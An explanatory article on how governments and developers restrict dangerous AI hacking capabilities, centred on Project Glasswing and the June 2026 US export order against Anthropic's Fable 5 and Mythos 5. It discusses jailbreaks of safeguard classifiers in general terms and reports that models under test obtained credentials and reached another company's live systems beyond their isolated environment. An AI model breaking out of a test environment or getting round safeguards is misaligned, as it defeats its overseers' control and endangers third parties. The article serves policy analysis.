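# State Control and Restricted Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities

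## What does restricting an AI capability mean?

Restricting an artificial intelligence (AI) capability means allowing only approved users to access it. A capability is something a model can do for its user, such as translating a contract or finding an unnoticed flaw in a program. Most capabilities raise no question of national security. In 2026, governments focused most on the ability to find software flaws and exploit them, which means using them to break into systems. People need this skill both to repair their own computer systems and to break into other people's.

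The companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, restricted AI capabilities before governments did. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline worldwide for about two and a half weeks. People disagree about whether a state should have that power and whether using it does any good. Much of the disagreement depends on what a state restricts and whether it can take that back once others have it.

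### What a state can and cannot recall

A model is separate from its capabilities, and one model can offer different capabilities to different people. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the public version of Claude Opus 5.5 blocks most cyber work, while approved security professionals use the same model with fewer blocks. A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, can give the capability to unapproved users. Several models can also share a capability, so switching off one model does not eliminate it. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have models comparable to its best within 6 to 12 months.

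A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's consent. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and no state can recall them. A government can punish people within its borders for sharing copies, but copies on foreign machines will still work.

Most users of frontier models never receive the weights. They have remote access, which means they send requests over the internet and the provider runs the model on its computers and returns the answers. A provider can end this access within hours, on its own initiative or under orders, but users keep the answers they already have. A company that used a model to list the flaws in its software still has the list. A rival that has collected enough answers can train its own model on them to copy the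 original's abilities, a practice known as distillation.

States can also restrict AI capabilities by controlling chips. Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of specialised processors, and two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power used for this, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Those countries are, in practice, the United States and China. A state can refuse to license the next shipment of chips, and it can order data centres on its own soil to stop renting machines to a customer, but it normally cannot switch off chips that have already been shipped. Control over chips still matters for open-weight models because the largest are far too big to run on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the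 weights.

### Degrees of control

Governments and companies have used, or proposed, controls of very different strength. From the mildest to the most intrusive, they are:

1. Voluntary testing. The developer lets a government examine a model before release and keeps the decision to release it. Executive Order 14409, which the White House published on 2 June 2026, provides for such a preview of "covered" frontier models, meaning those that meet a classified threshold.
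2. Staged release. The developer publishes weaker versions first and watches what people do with them, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.
3. Lists of approved users. Only chosen organisations, often called trusted partners, may use the model, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing.
4. Export licences. The developer needs official permission before it supplies foreigners, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the June 2026 order. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one named company at once, by an "is-informed letter". US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, a "deemed export".
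5. Ordered withdrawal. The state makes the developer end access that people already have. The June 2026 order had this effect too, because both models were already in use.
6. State ownership. The government holds part or all of the company, as the United States has done on a small scale since 2025 with its 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel.

A company can do the testing, staging and listing by itself, but licences, withdrawal orders and public ownership need a state. The ranking is rough, since a state can also make a mild measure compulsory. Published law allows the EU's AI Office to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the American preview, which is voluntary but uses criteria that outsiders cannot see. It is unclear which approach gives a government more control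 in practice.

### Denial, withdrawal and threats

Denial keeps a capability from someone who never had it. When Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations in April 2026, it denied the model to everyone else, and nobody outside the group had to change what they were already doing. Withdrawal takes a capability away from someone who relies on it. In June 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

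Deterrence and compellence both work through the prospect of harm, and losing access to an AI model can be that harm. Suppose that one country's power companies check their software with a model that runs in another country. The supplying state warns that it will end the service if the first country invades its neighbour, and the warning prevents the invasion. This is deterrence, the use of a threat to prevent an act. Now suppose that the troops have already crossed the border, and the supplying state ends the service until they go home. This is compellence, in which the harm continues until the other side does what is demanded. A surprise cut-off may still protect the supplier or punish the user, but it cannot have deterred the act that provoked it, because the user had no warning.

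A supplier's leverage is the influence it gains from another party's dependence. Denying a model to an organisation that has never used it gives the supplier little leverage, because the organisation loses nothing, although the promise of access may give some. Users can reduce a supplier's leverage by hedging, which means paying for alternatives in advance so that losing access would do less harm. Keeping an open-weight model ready for use is one of the hedges that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend to states with no frontier developer of their own.

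### GPT-2 and staged release

Developers began withholding models well before any government asked them to. In February 2019 OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It could continue a prompt in plausible prose, and about half of its attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit who did so first and to give the field time to discuss the matter.

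In May 2019 OpenAI named its method staged release, which meant releasing a family of models gradually and evaluating the effects after each stage. MIT Technology Review reported that the first public version was 8 per cent of the size of the full model and the next about a quarter. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model under agreements with OpenAI. The company weighed how easily people could use each size, how soon others would replicate it, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. According to OpenAI's timeline of that year, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a comparable model, GROVER, and also withheld its large versions.

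OpenAI published the weights of the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. By then, its partners at Cornell University had found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. This evidence does not show whether the nine-month delay prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent. Either way, staged release only postponed OpenAI's loss of control, since it could no longer withhold the model once the full weights were public.

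### Trusted access at OpenAI

The programmes of 2026 instead keep the weights on computers that the developer or its cloud partners run, and the developer gives different users different levels of access. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its strongest model for security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that it looks at people as well as requests because a request to find vulnerabilities in code can be worded the same way whether it comes from a programmer who means to fix them or from a thief. Individuals could pass an automated identity check, while teams that needed more permissive models could apply to an invite-only programme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work.

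In April OpenAI began to extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added more tiers. Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 further trained to refuse fewer security requests. It can also help analyse finished software without the source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. OpenAI reserved the right to limit uses it could not observe, such as those of customers whose data it does not retain.

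OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promises objective criteria in place of case-by-case choices. But OpenAI still writes the criteria, and it first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to security vendors, organisations and researchers that it had vetted.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and that only selected organisations would use it, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash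 any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic attributes these results to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. This makes the capability hard to restrict, because there is no separate hacking component to leave out. The developer has to block harmful uses while allowing ordinary programming. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either.

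Eleven launch partners joined Anthropic: the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to use the model for defensive security work and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

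Opinion on the restriction was divided. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers, sounded necessary to him. RUSI notes that others saw a publicity stunt, and Woodward and Rogoyski observe that heavily indebted AI companies have been mixing product releases with announcements of danger. The commercial motive is real, but so were the flaws found in OpenBSD and FFmpeg, which their maintainers patched. The patches do not show whether the fifty or so organisations Anthropic chose were the right ones to have the model first.

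By 2 June, the group's first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic had announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including many in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

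In August, Anthropic put the successor model into Claude Security, its code-scanning product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it moved to three access tiers that security teams can apply for, and it placed Glasswing's members in one called Specialized Access. The programme had by then found many flaws, but Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding flaws had become easy, and the company had already identified verifying, disclosing and patching them as the slow part.

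### From company lists to government approval

By the middle of 2026, a few American companies held the most capable models and kept lists of who could use them. A government that wanted a say over access could instruct these companies without building a system of its own. In the executive order of 2 June, the US government asked for an early look at new models. Ten days later, it gave Anthropic a mandatory order.

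In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic would now need explicit government approval for the partner list of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI for that of Daybreak, a similar programme. One source connected the change with Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* concludes that the government has acquired control over distribution without legislation. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases and said participation was voluntary. The report of a formal approval requirement rests on unnamed sources, but OpenAI had said publicly in June that it would limit new models to trusted partners to comply with government requests.

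## What happened when the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after the White House published its executive order on frontier models, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked help with hacking and with sensitive biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Only a small group of organisations that already had Claude Mythos Preview, including Project Glasswing's partners, could use it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Both versions cost $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million produced, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

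Because the two versions were the same model underneath, only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking skills. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block it when they detect a harmful request. Anthropic set them to also block ambiguous requests and many that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this buffer as a safety margin, larger than in any of the company's earlier launches. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful uses. Anthropic warned at launch that probably no model could resist every narrower jailbreak.

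The government had already begun to distrust Anthropic over who could use Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials approved the company's list of 111 trusted organisations, and that the company later told them it had added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some news reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had cut the firm off without any such threat. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

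### Amazon's warning and the Commerce letter

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. Herrera and Nolan report that the officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

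Accounts differ on how Friday 12 June began. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence "until further notice" before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and invoked the Export Control Reform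 Act of 2018, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers remote access. Users had lost access to both models by about 10 pm.

The order barred foreign users, but not Americans, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule on deemed exports extended it to foreigners inside the United States, so it covered a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign staff as well as a company in Paris. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers and left its other models running. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls of this kind can also lock out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the problem.

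### Two accounts of the flaw

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump and used to be his AI and crypto czar, published the administration's side on X on 13 June. He said this was what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his post and Anthropic's reply. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) includes further accounts from unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic.

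| Point in dispute | Sacks and administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers found | A way past the guardrails between Fable 5 and the full cyber capabilities of Mythos | A narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws, all previously known |
| How serious it was | Serious, because it could put a cyberweapon into use | Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws |
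| How Anthropic responded | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| Whether Fable 5 should have been public | Anthropic knew that a jailbreak could happen and released it anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |

Both sides agree that the jailbreak existed. On 12 June Anthropic mentioned only that it had exposed minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had run the same tasks on other models and found that many weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own weaker models. If those results are right, the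 jailbreak would have given an attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere.

Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal at stake, but it got some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the model had given the sort of help that software defenders need. Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report, but more than 80 security executives and experts also backed the company in an open letter.

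Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such assessments come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the department. Neither his quoted testimony nor the quoted parts of Lutnick's letters include any test results. Nobody disputes that Mythos 5 is very good at hacking, but Sacks's case also depends on the claim that the jailbreak gave Fable 5's users that ability. The published evidence counts against that claim, though the government may have evidence it has not made public.

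Whether Anthropic "refused" depends on what officials asked for. The models stayed online after the 90-minute deadline, so the company did decline to take them down before it had a written order. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that senior White House officials told Politico the controls were a last resort and that Bessent had warned Amodei he was making a bad decision. The charge that Anthropic would not repair the flaw is harder to assess. It eventually repaired the flaw with a newly trained classifier, which probably no company could train and test in an afternoon. The only sure way to comply within the deadline was to switch the models off.

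The evidence that the government approved the launch in advance also comes only from Anthropic's side. Anthropic claims it had explicit approval, and a person close to the company told Reuters the same. Another told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. Anthropic did not need government approval to release the model, because the preview in the executive order was voluntary. Still, if officials had tested Fable 5 and let the launch go ahead, they had already accepted some risk of narrow jailbreaks, since Anthropic had warned of them.

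The jailbreak may not have been the only motive. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly on suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak with it, which is compatible with the source's account. Sacks denied that the restrictions were connected to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

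### From impasse to withdrawal

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the two sides were at an impasse. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build such guardrails.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic and whether they gave it a chance to fix the problem. Four of the questions concerned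 lifting the order or granting a licence, including what criteria the department would use and who would decide. The members asked for a reply by 26 June.

That day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) puts the number of approved institutions at more than 100, including major companies and government agencies.

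On Tuesday 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Wednesday 1 July, more than 18 days after it became unavailable. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

Reports differ on when access to Mythos 5 returned and who received it first. Axios described Anthropic's most powerful models as back online on 27 June, but reported in the same article that the company was still working to restore access to Mythos 5 and that Fable 5 was still off. DW wrote that the first users were a small group of American cybersecurity firms, while Anthropic described them more broadly as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic confirmed in its 30 June post that some of these organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after the 26 June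 approval, but did not give the exact day.

Anthropic announced in a 1 July update that access to both models "is now restored", but not everyone who had been using Mythos 5 got it back. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more of Glasswing's domestic and international partners. Lutnick had already dropped the licence requirement for every country, so the export order does not explain why foreign partners still had to wait. Mythos has remained restricted since then. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers the latest version only to vetted security teams and life scientists.

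### The terms of the return

The main technical change was a new classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure covers only that technique and does not measure how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

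According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, it is awkward for the government, because Kessler credited CAISI with assessing frontier models and Sacks said the old safeguards had failed. But Anthropic does not give CAISI's figures or say when CAISI tested the older version.

Lutnick attached conditions to the withdrawal. Frenkel and Swanson, who described his letter of 30 June in the New York Times, list three undertakings by Anthropic:

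- to detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for these models and future ones;
- to inform the government of any malicious activity.

The Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Lutnick also wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The word "approve" goes further than the voluntary preview in the executive order.

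Anthropic published its own, longer set of promises. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them. It will report significant jailbreaks to the government and share its threat intelligence before publishing it. It also promised to provide computing power for government research and to work on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

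Anthropic began to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Neither side had such a scale in June. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily someone could learn of it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. It might score higher on the third, because Anthropic's own officials told the government that the jailbreak was relatively simple. People could still disagree about how much weight to give each score.

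Both sides compromised. The published terms do not require guardrails that nobody can bypass, and Anthropic accepted continuing obligations that cover models it had not yet built. It is still unclear which of the changes led the Commerce Department to lift the order.

### Whom the order was meant to influence

*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 12 June, which Reuters saw, cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. But the licence requirement applied to all foreigners everywhere, including citizens of allied countries, and Anthropic already blocked its products inside China. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the risk of military intelligence use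 to justify a worldwide licence requirement that covers every foreign person.

The order cut off foreign users without accusing them of anything or asking anything of them. A hospital in Japan that relied on Fable 5 could do nothing to get it back. Anthropic could in principle have applied for a licence on the hospital's behalf, but there were no public criteria for getting one, and Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". The order could not have deterred any foreign government, since it came without a warning, or compelled one, since it contained no demand.

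Officials made demands only of Anthropic. They told the company to fix the flaw or remove the models, imposed the controls when it did neither, and lifted them after it changed its safeguards and made commitments about future models. This was compellence directed at an American company, though foreign users bore part of the burden.

The order may also deter other American developers from skipping the preview. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers now know his bureau can restrict the spread of their models if they bypass the executive order's process. The preview is still legally voluntary, but a developer that skips it now has reason to expect a letter like the one Anthropic received.

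## When is a capability dangerous enough to restrict?

In June 2026 the US government judged that the hacking skills of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were too dangerous for foreigners to use. It published no standard for that judgement, and the threshold in its executive order is secret, so outsiders have to reconstruct the argument. A case for state restriction of a capability needs roughly these premises:

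1. Some people would use the capability to do severe harm.
2. It would help them much more than the tools they already have.
3. Defenders would not gain enough from the same capability to offset the harm.
4. The developer will not prevent the harm unaided, because most of the cost falls on other people.
5. A restriction would keep the capability away from those who would misuse it.
6. No milder measure would do as well.

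If any of these premises is false, the argument fails or at least needs revision. The premise about the developer justifies state involvement, because a company that itself bore all the harm from misuse would have enough reason to prevent it.

### Strategic assets

Governments often call goods "strategic" without saying what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose that an asset is strategic when it needs attention from the highest levels of the state, because firms and individual branches of the military will not manage it well by themselves. They put this into a formula:

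strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party making the decision, as when a railway raises the value of farms along the line. Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality affects one nation differently from its rivals, not public ownership.

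Because the factors multiply, a score near zero on any one keeps the result near zero. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it creates no externality that needs the state's attention. Basic medical research has large externalities, but its benefits spread to rivals too. Aircraft engines score high on all three factors. Ding and Dafoe do not measure the factors, but invented numbers can illustrate the formula. An asset that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets a result of about 0.08, less than the 0.125 of an asset that scores 0.5 on all three.

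They distinguish three "strategic logics", which are kinds of externality:

- Cumulative: early producers build up advantages that newcomers struggle to match. China's makers of aircraft engines still lagged behind the leaders despite state support, because research is expensive and experience counts for a lot.
- Infrastructure: the asset improves much of the economy or the armed forces, so no single firm or service captures the full benefit. Germany had an early lead in radar, but its navy did not share the work with its air force, while Britain built radar into a national air defence system.
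- Dependency: supply comes from few sources and has few substitutes, so someone can cut it off. Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, and in the First World War a British blockade kept them from Germany's explosives industry.

All three logics apply to AI, but Ding and Dafoe considered infrastructure the most central, because AI can improve many industries and may take decades to spread through them. They thought dependency had received too much attention. American firms had about half the world market for chip-making equipment, which gave the US government leverage over China. But using that leverage could also shift sales, and the experience gained from them, to competitors in Europe and Japan.

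The formula is years older than any model that could carry out a network attack, and it needs some care when applied to one. Hacking ability is important, and its externality is large, since a hospital that loses its records suffers harm that the model's developer does not. Nationalization is harder to score. Firefox has the same flaws in Chicago and Shanghai, so a patch protects both cities, while a secret stock of unpatched flaws benefits only the state that holds it. The same model can therefore be more strategic when people use it to attack software than when they use it to repair software.

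### Five tests for a restriction

A high strategic level could justify a subsidy as easily as a ban, and Ding and Dafoe warn against going straight from identifying a strategic asset to setting policy for it. The other five premises are tests of whether restriction is the right response.

Severity is the first test because even a restriction that works has drawbacks. Rozenshtein reports that days before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found that it presented "unacceptable risks", with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. Anthropic's framework for cyber risk has two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations alone and invents new methods. Anthropic's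 *System Card* (2026) for the June models puts Mythos 5 in Tier 1, although the company added safeguards because the model performed so strongly. The US government either set a lower threshold than Anthropic or had different evidence.

One test of whether a capability is dangerous enough to restrict is how much more a user can do with the model than without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended this test, under the name "marginal risk", in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They complained that studies of misuse often left out the comparison with existing tools such as web search. The test's weakness is that the baseline moves. If every developer compares its new model with the latest public one, each step can look small while the total grows large. A fixed comparison, such as what an attacker could do in 2024, avoids this, but it can still support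 withholding a model after equivalents are on sale, when withholding it achieves little.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) makes the main argument about the balance between attack and defence, which is that more investment on both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws, and that attacker and defender each independently find a share *p* of them. The attacker can then expect to hold 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws that the defender has missed. That is about one flaw if both find 1 per cent, 25 if both find half, and about one again if both find 99 per cent.

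This calculation assumes the defender repairs everything it finds. If it repairs only half, at 99 per cent the attacker still has about 50 usable flaws. Much of the disagreement over whether powerful models favour defenders is about how quickly flaws can be repaired. Anthropic identified repair as the slow part of Project Glasswing. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is more hopeful. It proposes using AI not only to find flaws but also to harden systems, investigate threats and automate the response. Giving defenders a model first can help them through the dangerous middle stage if they patch quickly while they have the lead.

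In 1982, the US National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, which considered whether to restrict university research that might help the Soviet Union. A central concern was whether control could work. One of the panel's conditions for restricting research was that the United States be the only source of the technology, or that any other sources be friendly countries with equally secure controls. A guest commentary for RUSI argues that AI hacking is unlikely to meet this condition, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a system for finding vulnerabilities from the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group. It concludes that the capability is likely to spread.

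Restricting who may use a model also does not prevent accidents at the company developing it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI tested several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Corson's panel also favoured strict controls on narrow areas over loose controls on broad ones. The same idea is behind asking for the narrowest measure, as Rozenshtein does with the June order. In his view, concern about certain dangerous outputs could justify a ban on all foreign access only if the filters meant to block those outputs did not work. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 through an exploit-writing benchmark, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. They are good at catching open attempts,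 but this result is little evidence of how well they catch a user who is trying to evade them.

### Measured hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the cyber skills of models since 2023. It uses short challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and "ranges", simulated networks that take many linked steps to break through. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges. No model had solved any before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

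AISI's testers told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The result therefore shows that the model could take over a small, poorly protected network once it was inside.

A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Mythos 5 also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts but did not finish Cooling Tower. Neither model completed a third range, Doing Life, which adds antivirus software and other basic defences, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

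*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the trend from short tasks. For each model, it estimates the length of the longest tasks the model can complete at least 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or just under threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each of eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to measure its limit. With only six such tasks, AISI cannot say whether a faster trend has begun.

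Developers run their own measurements, which are more detailed but less independent. Those in the Anthropic system card come from models with the safeguards off:

| Benchmark and what it counts | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz: projects' entry points where the model found a flaw and gained at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
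| ExploitBench: stages of an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine completed | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147: attempts that turned a known crash into a working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and the public Opus 4.8 depends heavily on the task. Opus 4.8 was almost as good at reproducing a known flaw, but it rarely turned a Firefox crash into a working exploit, while Mythos 5 did so in 221 of 250 attempts. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to defeat. Even so, under the extra-help test, the main capability to withhold in June was building exploits.

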